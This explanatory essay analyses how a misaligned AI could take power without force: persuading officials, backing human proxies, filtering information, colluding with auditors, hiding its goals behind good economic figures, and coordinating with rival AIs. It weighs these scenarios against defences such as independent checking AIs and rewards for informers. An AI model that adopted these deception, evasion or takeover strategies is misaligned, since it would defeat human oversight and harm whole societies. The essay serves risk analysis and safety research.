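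These experiments don't cover the effects of who the candidates are or what positions they take, which an AI might find easier to influence than voters. If it persuaded a leading candidate to drop a promise to regulate AI, it wouldn't need to persuade that candidate's voters of anything. An AI that could swing elections would still depend on the winners doing what it wanted in office.

### Why leaders might trust an AI adviser

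In a small group, changing one or two minds can be enough to change the group's decision. Suppose that six members of a ten-member committee oppose giving an AI wider access to government systems, and that the AI has a 20% chance of changing each opponent's mind. It needs two of them for a majority, and its chance of persuading at least two is 34%. If the committee makes three such decisions in a year, the AI has a 72% chance of winning at least one. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that members and meetings are independent, although committee members obviously influence one another. But the AI can try again after a defeat, and the committee may find it hard to revoke access once it has granted it.

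*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the 2026 forum post with the example of the disloyal adviser, describes how an AI could win over a politician. The author has run tabletop exercises based on AI 2027 and thinks most players underestimate how persuasive the AIs would be. In the post, the politician's AI assistant gains her trust by repeatedly being right, rather than through the clever sales pitch that players may imagine. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs while her approval rating collapsed. Since then she has listened when it disagrees with her.

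When a politician's AI assistant tells her that her adviser is undermining her, other people seem to confirm it. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent. A think tank publishes a report, written by an AI, with graphs that make his past advice look bad. Constituents send angry emails, some written by the same AI, about the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks her assistant for evidence against its claim, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available.

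Much of the reason the politician is persuaded is that her sources seem to agree. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that her adviser is disloyal, then hears six reports, each of which would double the odds on its own. Her suspicion should rise to 39% if the reports are independent, but only to 2% if they all go back to one AI, because they then count as a single report. To know which is the case, she would have to find out where each report came from, and people who use AI for their work don't always mention it.

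The author also argues that politicians will have good reasons to trust such an assistant, and that those who don't will gradually lose influence to those who do. Someone who checks everything the AI tells them works more slowly than a rival who doesn't, just as a company with many rules for its employees may be slower than one with few.

But a record of good advice is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. It shows that the AI is competent, but a disloyal AI waiting for the right moment would also give good advice. If the politician initially thought there was a 5% chance that the AI was disloyal, she should still think the chance is about 5% after 200 pieces of good advice. In practice, she would probably stop considering the possibility long before then.

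### Which of the post's replies have evidence behind them

The post's best evidence counters the objection that governments will adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen. In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He said the department would "very soon" have leading models on all its networks, including the classified ones. The US government also set up a Tech Force of about 1,000 specialists to speed up adoption. In Canada, Rob Ashton, a party leadership candidate who campaigned against AI replacing workers, used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions on Reddit, though his staff may have done it.

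These examples show that officials use AI, but not that it changes their decisions. The author simply asserts that a large majority of people will trust AI as it becomes more useful.

The post answers the objection that people are hard to convince of things they have reasons not to believe. It lists what shapes beliefs, including the source's record, the views of colleagues and authorities, repetition, self-interest and evidence. An AI could use nearly all of these, for example by presenting a policy as good for a politician's re-election. This is a proper argument that doesn't rely on any mysterious power over the mind, but the post has no data on how much each factor counts. It concedes that active suspicion and efforts to check claims are the hardest things for an AI to overcome, but asserts that most officials won't make the effort.

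The claim that doubters fall behind is also an assertion. It would be convincing if doubters had to check everything. But a minister who takes a thousand minor decisions a year, and five that affect how much control people have over AI, could accept the AI's advice on the minor ones and have people investigate the other five independently, which would take very little time. Recognising the five would be hard, because a decision about which company supplies a ministry's software can look minor.

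The remaining objection is that someone would notice the lie and speak up. The post argues that an AI which filters a politician's information could leave the correction out or summarise it unfairly. This seems right for a politician who gets most of her information through one assistant. The historical argument is weaker. The post claims that people have a dismal record of giving up false beliefs, and cites tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe. Internal documents later showed that many of them knew it was harmful, so the example shows lying more than false belief. The public did eventually learn the truth, but it took decades, and an AI might not need that long to gain power. The post leaves open whether rival AIs would expose the lie.

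Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* and found highly mixed views on which persuasion risks are greatest.

### How the US Congress uses AI now

AI hasn't yet earned the kind of trust in Congress that the post describes. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff use Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation, and that congressional lawyers say fixing these drafts takes them longer than writing a bill themselves.

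The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian-language article from August 2026, summarises Politico's reporting on the widespread use of ChatGPT and Claude by congressional staff to write bills. The House of Representatives has an office of lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal text. In the first 60 days of the current Congress, this office received 5,623 requests, 72% more than two years earlier. Wade Ballou, who ran it until 2024, said that AI would miss the differences between a tax deduction, a tax credit, an exemption and a grant. Another source pointed out that a bill which defines "state" as one of the 50 states excludes the District of Columbia and Native American reservations from federal programmes.

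To insert something into a law unnoticed, an AI would have to get it past these lawyers, who read drafts closely and already distrust AI-written ones. But the office was already at its limit before AI drafts arrived, and The Insider warns that delays could lead members to introduce AI-written bills without consulting the office. So far, nobody has found that AI wrote all of any bill that either chamber has voted on.

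Congressional staff rarely admit to using AI, and one told Politico that the subject was still taboo. In June, critics attacked Representative Anna Paulina Luna for submitting a Claude-written description of an amendment, though she said a person had written the amendment itself. This counts against the claim that doubters fall behind, because a politician who visibly relies on AI currently risks ridicule. Secrecy could also help a misaligned AI, because when staff hide their use of a chatbot, it is harder to see that several opinions came from the same system.

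Some legislators hardly use AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports criticism that politicians can't grasp how rapidly AI is changing if they don't use it. A legislator who has never used a chatbot may still read a briefing that a staffer's chatbot wrote. An AI could slant that briefing, but it couldn't build the kind of relationship with the legislator that Agent-5 builds with officials in AI 2027 by talking to them for hours every day.

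### Whether an AI could back human leaders

Instead of persuading the people in power, an AI could help other people replace them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, argues that an AI could pick a human proxy, or more realistically several, and help them take over a country, putting more effort into the ones who made progress. As evidence that this can work, the post cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, who rose to power with only human abilities.

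In the author's view, the power of a twentieth-century dictator would be enough for an AI to take over. Stalin could order his subjects to build an atomic bomb, and a dictator who followed an AI's advice could likewise order them to build the factories and robots the AI needs to do without people. Modern surveillance would make it easier to check that subordinates were obeying.

The author wrote the post in reply to a friend who thinks there is mostly an "efficient market for power". In an efficient market, easy money is rare because traders quickly copy any trick that works. Similarly, people who compete for power watch one another, and when someone gains an advantage by a new method, rivals copy the method or unite against that person. People in a society have time to notice that something strange is happening and begin to resist, whereas a hacker can break into a computer in a moment.

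History offers some support to both of them. Hitler's rivals in Germany and Napoleon's in France failed to stop them, but foreign armies defeated Hitler after 12 years in power and Napoleon after about 15. If an AI needed only five years to build its robots, such a defeat would come too late. But the war that ended Hitler's rule also destroyed much of German industry, which is the kind of damage a misaligned AI would want to avoid.

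A more basic problem is that the post looks only at people who succeeded. It argues that Lenin and Hitler were not merely lucky, because they were unusually open about wanting power and wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. This suggests that ambition helps, but doesn't show how often it is enough. Suppose a country has 1,000 people with equally ruthless plans, and one of them becomes dictator. Historians will find that person's plans, even though each of the 1,000 had only a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The post accepts that most such people fail, and relies on backing several proxies at once to overcome the odds.

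If each proxy had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an AI with 100 proxies would have a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, because proxies in the same country would compete for the same position, and an army loyal to the constitution would stop all of them. Each proxy could also expose the AI. If the chance of that were 2% per proxy, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 did so. The AI could lower this risk by hiding its plans from the proxies, since an ambitious politician would only need to believe that they had an excellent assistant.

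The author thinks the heads of AI companies would be the most obvious targets because they tend to expect good things from AI and, like most people, are fond of what they helped make. Through such a company, an AI could reach almost a billion users and put spyware into much of the world's software. This is a sensible guess about where an AI would start, but it rests on an opinion about the characters of a few executives.

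The post also cites "AI psychosis" as evidence that AI can get people to act for it. In these cases, people become deluded during long conversations with chatbots and damage their own lives. The post acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Few of them would be much use for running a political movement.

Even with a dictator on its side, an AI that still needed human workers would have to wait for robots to replace them. One commenter on the post expects that the AI would meanwhile speed up the robots' deployment and convince everyone that researchers had solved the alignment problem.

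Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all came to power in times of war, revolution or economic collapse. The author expects AI to cause crises that a proxy could exploit, for instance through unemployment. That could happen, but the proxy would need angry people, so an AI following this plan would have no reason to keep the public content. Pacification is more like the rule of some modern autocrats, who rely on citizens being fairly satisfied.

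### Rulers who survive by seeming competent

*How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), by the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman, analyses autocrats who hold elections, use violence sparingly and stay in power mainly by convincing citizens that they govern well. Its examples include Alberto Fujimori's Peru, Mahathir Mohamad's Malaysia and Vladimir Putin's Russia, and it describes Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore as a pioneer.

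In the model, the ruler is either competent or incompetent, and a small informed elite knows which, but the public doesn't. The public judges the ruler by its own living standards, by state propaganda and by what the elite says in independent media, and it overthrows him if it decides he is incompetent. An incompetent ruler therefore has to persuade the public that he is competent, and buy off or censor the elite. In most versions of the model, he uses force against the public only when these methods have failed, because violence shows people that he is in trouble.

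Propaganda, bribes and censors cost money, which the ruler has to raise through taxes or take from public services. If he spends too little, the elite tell the public the truth, but if he spends too much, people notice that they are worse off and begin to doubt him anyway. He can survive as long as the economy doesn't suffer too large a shock.

Citizens in the model know that rulers have a reason to lie, but propaganda still works on them. A competent ruler can produce convincing evidence of his competence for free, while an incompetent one has to pay to fake it and sometimes spends the money on other things. Convincing propaganda is therefore some evidence that the ruler is competent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent ruler produces convincing propaganda every year and an incompetent one does so in 60% of years. Citizens who start out undecided should be about 63% sure that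 the ruler is competent after one convincing year and 93% sure after five. An incompetent ruler who survives his early years can therefore gain an excellent reputation among citizens who reason correctly from what they see.

Rulers can choose between buying the elite and censoring it. Morocco's monarchy has preferred patronage, while Iran has some of the strictest internet censorship in the world. When either method would work, buying the elite gives the ruler better odds of survival. Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. An army can be modeled the same way, with the top generals as the informed elite and the ordinary soldiers as the public.

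Data on autocrats fit parts of this theory. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, found that 62% of dictators who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. They also used Gallup surveys from more than 120 countries to compare university graduates, a rough proxy for the informed elite, with other people. Where the press was free, both groups were equally likely to say so. As censorship increased, graduates became less likely than others to call the media free, by up to almost 8 percentage points.

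Graduates in authoritarian states also approved less of their leaders, although they were more satisfied with their own lives. Guriev and Treisman infer that graduates know more about how badly their leaders govern. But graduates may also dislike authoritarian rule more, whatever they know about a particular ruler.

An economic downturn can break this kind of rule, because people who lose their jobs know it even if television tells them the economy is doing well. In the model, rulers who rely on censorship spend relatively more on it in bad times. As Turkey's economic growth fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012, the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49. Violence can also destroy a ruler's image if it is exposed. After Philippine soldiers shot the opposition leader Benigno Aquino in 1983, a protest movement grew, eventually splitting the army and bringing down Ferdinand Marcos.

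Long-term prosperity is also a threat, because it produces more educated people, and eventually the ruler can't afford to buy off or censor them all. Taiwan went from this kind of autocracy to democracy in the 1990s. Guriev and Treisman conclude that in highly developed countries the informed elite is generally too large for manipulation to work. If that also holds for an AI, it would find it very hard to pacify the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are.

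An AI might get around this limit, though. It could produce propaganda and filter information far more cheaply than a government can, so living standards would suffer less. It could also shrink the informed elite without bribing or silencing anyone. Journalists and professors threaten an autocrat because they can find things out for themselves. If they came to rely on an AI for information, they would know little more than anyone else about what the AI wanted to hide.

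Removing the ruler might not help either. In the model, people who discover that their ruler is incompetent can solve the problem by replacing him. But if a misaligned AI were advising the government, the next president might consult the same AI.

An autocrat hides his incompetence, which sooner or later affects wages and prices, but a misaligned AI would hide its goals and might be extremely competent. If its advice made people richer, citizens who judged it by their living standards would trust it more every year. The people best placed to discover its goals would be those who train and test AI systems, perhaps a few thousand employees at a handful of companies. They are a much smaller group than the educated class of a modern country, but the AI couldn't openly buy their silence as Montesinos did with the television stations, because offering a bribe would reveal that it had something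 to hide.

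## How conditions could look good while control is being lost

A misaligned AI that helped to govern a country well wouldn't have to lie to people about how they were doing. If wages rose and doctors cured more diseases, people would be right to think they were doing well. For the AI to take over this way, they would only have to be wrong about who was in control and where the country was heading, and they could be wrong about both while being well informed about everything that affected their daily lives.

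Growth also makes it more expensive to change course. A country that stopped using AI in the first year of a boom might lose a few per cent of its income, but in the tenth year it might lose half, so even people who had become suspicious of the AI would have a strong reason to keep using it.

### What the usual figures leave out

People are in control when they can choose a goal and reach it. Economic output, employment, approval ratings and product reviews give some idea of how well people are getting what they want now, but they don't measure whether people could choose something else or reverse a decision that turned out badly.

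Imagine an island that hands over its power grid, port, banks and farms to AI over ten years. The figures are invented.

| | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 100 | 140 | 200 |
| Adults in work | 75% | 75% | 74% |
| People who approve of the government | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| Major decisions that people could overrule | 95% | 60% | 20% |

To overrule a decision, the islanders have to notice that it is bad, order a different one and get it carried out without wrecking the economy. The law still allows the cabinet to switch off the AI that runs the grid, just as it did ten years ago. In the first year, the cabinet could have switched it off and called back the old engineers, and the island would have lost electricity for a few days. By the tenth year, the engineers have retired or changed careers, and nobody has learned their jobs, so switching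 off the AI would leave the island without electricity for months.

If every major decision affects an equal share of output, the islanders could overrule decisions covering 95 units of output at the start and only 40 at the end. The output they control would fall by more than half during the best decade in their history. Newspapers would report only the first three rows of the table, because no statistical office collects data for the fourth.

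Depending on a technology doesn't by itself mean losing control. No modern country could give up electricity, but people can replace the managers of a power company. If the island's AI were obedient, the figure in the last row might rise, since the energy minister could order a change to the grid and have it done that afternoon. That figure depends largely on whether the AI would follow an order it had reason to resist, and the other three rows contain no information about that.

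### Christiano's first account: getting what you measure

Statistics can also become misleading because powerful systems are trying to improve them. The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he *should*. You can persuade Bob by trying many arguments on him and keeping the ones that work. To help him decide, you have to understand the question, because no quick measurement will show whether Alice's victory leads to the kind of society he wants, and trial and error is no use without one.

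Because machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, Christiano expects it to make goals that can be measured quickly much easier to pursue, and to help less with the goals people actually have. A police force, for example, can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. It is also easier to raise the satisfaction people report than to help them live well, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources.

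Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries, which would cut reports from 500 to 450. Making the reporting form longer and more confusing would prevent none, but if only 40% of victims then filled it in, reports would fall to 400. A system trained to reduce reported burglaries would choose the longer form.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites mathematical results showing that training an AI too hard on such a measure can worsen the outcome the developers wanted even as the score improves. There may be no limit to how much worse it gets.

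Christiano imagines this happening throughout society. Companies that maximise profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to change the world are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have succeeded. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and the accounts of what those problems are become more convincing. For a while people notice and choose better measures, but eventually this becomes too complicated for them and they leave it to machines, whose performance must also be measured.

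Looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals, though Christiano also expects people to actually become richer for a while. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In his scenario, many people sense a problem and some push for reform, but they have no clear idea of what to change, and educated people disagree in good faith about whether things are going well. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

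People have always manipulated targets, but when schools teach to the test or hospitals rearrange waiting lists, someone notices and changes the target. A commenter on the forum post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* argues that firms and governments pursuing easily measured goals are more successful and so come to control a growing share of resources. This would explain why bad measures spread, but not why they would become permanent, since voters can still regulate a rich company. Something would have to prevent people from correcting the measures, such as military competition or AI systems that stood to lose from the correction. If AI systems prevented it deliberately, bad measures would no longer be the only problem.

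### Christiano's second account: a world full of sensors

Christiano later wrote a more detailed story in which people are careful about their measures and lose control anyway. It starts with a boom in which AI runs factories, shipping and construction. Investors are afraid of missing out, and the American defence establishment wants the boom to go at least as fast as China's. People soon stop understanding the designs AI produces, so they judge the designs by results, such as whether products sell and cities survive in simulated wars.

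In one early failure, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the city's outgoing messages to make all seem well.

People respond sensibly by penalising AI systems for any fraud discovered later, adding satellites and cameras, and auditing the auditors. This works, and the systems learn to make sure nothing will look wrong next year either. But the automated factories now mostly make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives can talk about their companies only because AI assistants tell them what to say. People are healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have, and they are building huge numbers of beautiful new homes.

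Watchdogs could once explain why a particular change was dangerous, and their warnings led to reforms. As the economy becomes harder to understand, people can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. An AI auditor trained to be sceptical always finds a problem that it can't explain in terms people would understand, while other auditors find nothing, and people grow numb to the warnings. In the end, the machines take over the sensors and the data centres. They replace the data with images showing that everything is perfect, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

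A reader asked why no inspector AI would expose the plan for a reward. Christiano answered that if an AI could make the danger clear to people, they would already have trained one to do so. His story therefore depends on plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. That condition is hard to meet, because a plan to seize the data centres is easy to understand once somebody describes it. The hard part would have to be proving that some obscure piece of machinery was part of such a plan.

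Christiano's story, which he did not offer as a forecast, assumes that alignment is harder than he expected and that society handles AI more competently than he expected. It takes about three years to go from a slightly strange world to the end. He guessed that the real transition would take between 3 and 30 years, and thought a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

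### Bad measures and deliberate deceit

The factory that colluded with its auditors deceived people in the ordinary sense, but only to get the score its owners had trained it to get. In the pacification argument, the AI produces good news because it wants something else later, and the people reading the news are an obstacle.

The two problems need different remedies. The burglary system has no secret ambition for investigators to find, and the city could fix it by surveying residents about burglaries instead of counting reports. A better measure would help less against an AI with a hidden goal, because the AI would score well on the new measure too and keep waiting.

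Ordinary AI systems trained on customer ratings or approval figures could help an AI with its own plan. If doctored reports are common, an investigator who finds one will suspect a badly designed target before suspecting a plot. And if thousands of ordinary systems already kept people satisfied, the AI with a plan wouldn't have to pacify anyone itself. Christiano considers a version of his second story with such an AI. It doesn't need to take over the sensors, only to make sure that people can't repair the problem, and he thinks the failure would usually come somewhat earlier.

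However, systems that pursue different scores also interfere with one another. If a bank loses money on false accounts, its AI has a reason to expose them, and so does a competitor's AI. Christiano expects the AIs in his story to bring about a world of deluded humans if many of the AIs happen to prefer it, whether or not they explicitly coordinate, and he doesn't assume they are all on the same side. This is plausible for systems that all profit from cheerful reports, but less plausible for those that profit from catching fraud.

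### When the checks come from AI too

Anyone who doubted the official figures would look for other information, which might also come from AI. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Christiano points out that people currently have to understand a field quite well before they can put an AI to work in it. He expects AI to do this part of the work too, which would remove one of the ordinary reasons for people to learn how things work.

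Using one AI to check another helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI that writes reports makes a serious error in 5% of them. If an independent reviewer catches nine in ten of these errors, 0.5% of the reports are still wrong when they reach the minister. A reviewer built on the same model may miss the same errors as the writer and catch only two in ten, which leaves 4% wrong. A second independent reviewer would reduce the 0.5% to 0.05%, whereas a second copy of the same model might catch almost nothing new. In both cases the minister would see that two reviewers had approved the report.

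So far, few people depend on AI for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source. Press Gazette (2026) notes that this use is not rising in the UK or the US. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 75% of American adults said they never got news this way. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports that when news breaks, 1% of Americans turn first to a chatbot and 36% to a news organisation they prefer.

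The Reuters Institute found that about a third of people who use chatbots for news have them summarise it, and another third ask them whether a news source is reliable. If the chatbot were misaligned, it would be judging the journalists who might expose it. Across 27 countries and territories, 9% of people used chatbots for news but only 4% always or often clicked through to the original story. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted the news they got from AI, compared with 17% of other people. However, people who follow the news closely are the most likely to use chatbots for it, so most users probably have plenty of other sources.

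People who get news from AI assistants have good reason to check it. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, professional journalists examined more than 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. Almost half had at least one significant problem, and a fifth had major inaccuracies. In the BBC's results, the share with significant problems was 37%, down from 51% in an earlier study. Fewer errors help users but also make them less likely to check, so a rare deliberate falsehood would be harder to find. Still, about half of the Americans who get news from chatbots told Pew Research Center that they at least sometimes see news there that they think is wrong.

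### How people rely on AI in private

Anthropic has looked for a more personal kind of dependence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. They call this potential for disempowerment because they could see the conversation but usually not what happened afterwards.

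Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that would still be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. About 0.048% of all conversations showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. This is probably an underestimate, since people don't usually tell a chatbot what they did later.

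Claude seldom invented things in these conversations. More often it agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, and the user then built on its agreement. Some people asked it what to write to a partner or former partner, sent its message word for word and regretted it.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the ones with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even where users had adopted false beliefs. The proportion of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started rating their conversations.

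In a forum post about the work, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, the researchers say they believe the vast majority of AI use is beneficial. Their study has little direct connection to political power, as it covers single conversations, many about private life. But it shows that some people willingly hand over decisions that matter to them, without any AI planning it. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could spread to public life because people working with AI may outcompete people working without it, even if the AI users' work reflects their own values less and less.

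However, the pattern they found would not make a whole society content. An AI that agrees with everyone will confirm one person's belief that life is wonderful and another's that the government is following them. Many of the severe cases involved fear of persecution, and confirming that fear would not calm the person who has it. To produce general calm, an AI would have to contradict many of its users, who might like it less as a result.

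### Whether growth would reassure anybody

Americans are using AI more without becoming comfortable with it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily, but more adults expect AI to harm society than to help it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same survey of 5,119 people that 40% expect harm and nearly two-thirds think AI is advancing too quickly. The survey shows that people can find a product useful and still distrust where it is leading, a distinction that pacification is supposed to blur. It can't show how people would feel after ten years of rapid growth.

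People's mood doesn't reliably follow economic statistics either. In June 2022, American unemployment was 3.6%, close to a fifty-year low, yet the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment fell to what was then a record low. Prices were rising fast, and people noticed that more than the plentiful jobs. The economies of Egypt and Tunisia grew in the years before the uprisings of 2011, while Gallup found that fewer and fewer people in both countries rated their lives highly.

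National figures also don't show who gets the money. If US output doubled while workers' share of it fell from about 60% to 40%, workers as a group would earn a third more and might well be pleased. With the same growth in output, they would earn a third less if their share fell to 20%. Even in the first case, millions of people could lose their jobs while others got large raises.

The strongest objection to this part of the argument is that fast automation would alarm people long before they lost control. AI can do office work before robots can repair a power station, so many people could lose their jobs while the AI still needed human workers. They would then have a serious grievance and a good deal of power to act on it. Workers have reacted early to new machines before. English textile workers began smashing machines in 1811, when most British workers had never been inside a factory.

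Those workers lost after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and the government sent soldiers against them. Most of them couldn't vote, whereas office workers today can, and many work for governments, newspapers and AI companies. Early alarm gives people a chance to act, but institutions still have to respond. In the same survey, 67% of Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to manage it.

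Governments could also pay people to accept the change. Suppose a quarter of workers lose their jobs, and they had earned average wages, which together made up 15% of the original output. If output has risen by half, replacing their entire income would take 10% of it, and several European countries already spend more than that on public pensions. This would be harder if the layoffs came when output had risen by only 5%, because the same payments would take 14% of it and governments would have to raise the money before most voters had seen any benefit. No country has tried this on such a scale, so nobody knows whether the recipients would be satisfied.

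Even a frightened public might not stop the process. In Christiano's second account, many people are scared throughout the boom. They could still shut down the new factories, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and people are enjoying the new homes and products. This is a plausible way to lose control, but people in this situation know that they have a problem, so a treaty that let rival countries stop together could be enough to make them act.

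A misaligned AI that wanted to avoid frightening people could try to slow automation so that workers retired instead of losing their jobs. It would then need people's labour and have to stay undetected for longer. Even with a 90% chance of keeping its position each year, it would have only a 21% chance of keeping it for fifteen years.

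## What could expose or stop it

If a misaligned AI spends years keeping people content, they have that time to discover that it is misaligned. A competitor's AI might expose it, voters who never trusted AI might insist on inspections, or a cruder system might fail in public and make people wary. Companies and governments have also begun to write rules about manipulation. Most of these checks work best on a system that has already done something wrong, but the AI in this argument behaves well until it no longer has to.

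### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the race ending of AI 2027 underestimates humanity's ability to defend itself. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely change, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can install filters and sensors in people's buildings.

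Much of Buterin's essay is about biological weapons. He guesses that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and crude improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A biological attack would still put people in great danger, but an AI already in a strong position might not risk one that was likely to fail even in part.

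Such defences would also make pacification more attractive to a misaligned AI, because they lower its chance of winning by force. Buterin says his defences need local authorities that the AI doesn't control, computer systems that it can't hack all at once, and people who still want to defend themselves. An AI could remove the last condition by convincing the public that there is no threat and that anyone who prepares for one is a criminal.

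To protect against this, he proposes that people get their information from many separate sources, so he welcomes the fragmentation of social media despite the chaos. He also proposes that people have their own AI, which runs on their devices, is loyal to them and checks what other systems tell them. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans for scams and rumours on the user's phone. A much better version would give anyone facing a superhuman persuader an analyst on their side that was only slightly less capable.

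Buterin admits that getting everybody to use such tools within a few years would be very difficult. He thinks equipping politicians, civil servants and certain people inside companies might be enough, and says that in his experience many of them already consult several AIs. Starting with them is sensible, since Agent-5 influences officials in AI 2027. The idea is untested, because participants in the persuasion experiments had no second AI to consult.

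### Whether anyone would have a loyal AI

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong with his objections. His main objection is that in the race ending nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain's Chinese rival has AIs that could compete with Agent-5, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders would hardly trust a Chinese adviser. He imagines that the leading companies have bought, joined or crushed their other competitors by then. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the loyal analysts before Agent-5 can interfere.

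Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to delay that company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought a six-month delay would matter little, because an AI takeover and building physical defences would both take years. That argument applies better to physical defences such as air filters than to persuasion, since an AI can change what it tells people overnight. But an analyst less clever than the AI can still look up a source it cites and find that it doesn't exist.

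So far, rivals have stayed close. The leader on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has typically changed about every seven weeks, which supports Buterin's view. That could end if AI takes over AI research and one company gets far ahead. The index measures only the models' capabilities, so it can't show whether any of them would be loyal to the person asking.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, suggested that people's ability to tell whether an AI is aligned matters more than their ability to build an aligned one themselves. If so, misaligned AIs would have to keep people from discovering any reliable test of alignment. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain systems only somewhat better than humans.

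Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for more than two decades, doubted that anyone would build the defences in time. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions they developed while talking to chatbots, and why nobody had built one beforehand. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that such an AI may be technically feasible, but someone has to pay for it, and people with delusions have to be willing to use it.

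### Whether rival AIs would inform on one another

If every leading AI is misaligned, having several of them may not help. Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that such AIs would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. The AI researcher Abram Demski added that even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data, so the models might not differ much.

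Davidson asked why the AIs would side with each other. A single informer could expose the rest, and people could offer it a reward under laws they intend to keep. AIs that plan to break the law and deceive everyone have less reason to believe each other's promises. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another once they have won.

Whether an AI would inform on its fellow conspirators depends on how many there are and how much they want. Suppose three misaligned AIs have a 60% chance of taking over and would share the world equally. Each can then expect an average of 20% of the world's resources from the plot. If people offer an informer a tenth of the world's resources and have a 90% chance of keeping their word, informing yields an average of only 9%. People would have to offer over 22% to win over an AI that always wants more, and Finnveden doubts that they would credibly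 offer a large share.

The same offer is much more tempting if a tenth of the world would satisfy the AI completely, because informing would then give it everything it wants with 90% probability instead of 60%. It is also much more tempting if there are ten conspirators, because each one's stake is then worth only 6%, which is less than the offer is worth even to an AI that is never satisfied. The second case is a reason to want many independent developers, provided that the AIs can't punish an informer and that a larger conspiracy isn't much more likely to succeed. One participant in the discussion, Thane Ruthenis, rejected the idea, arguing that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or trust any enforcement tool it gave them.

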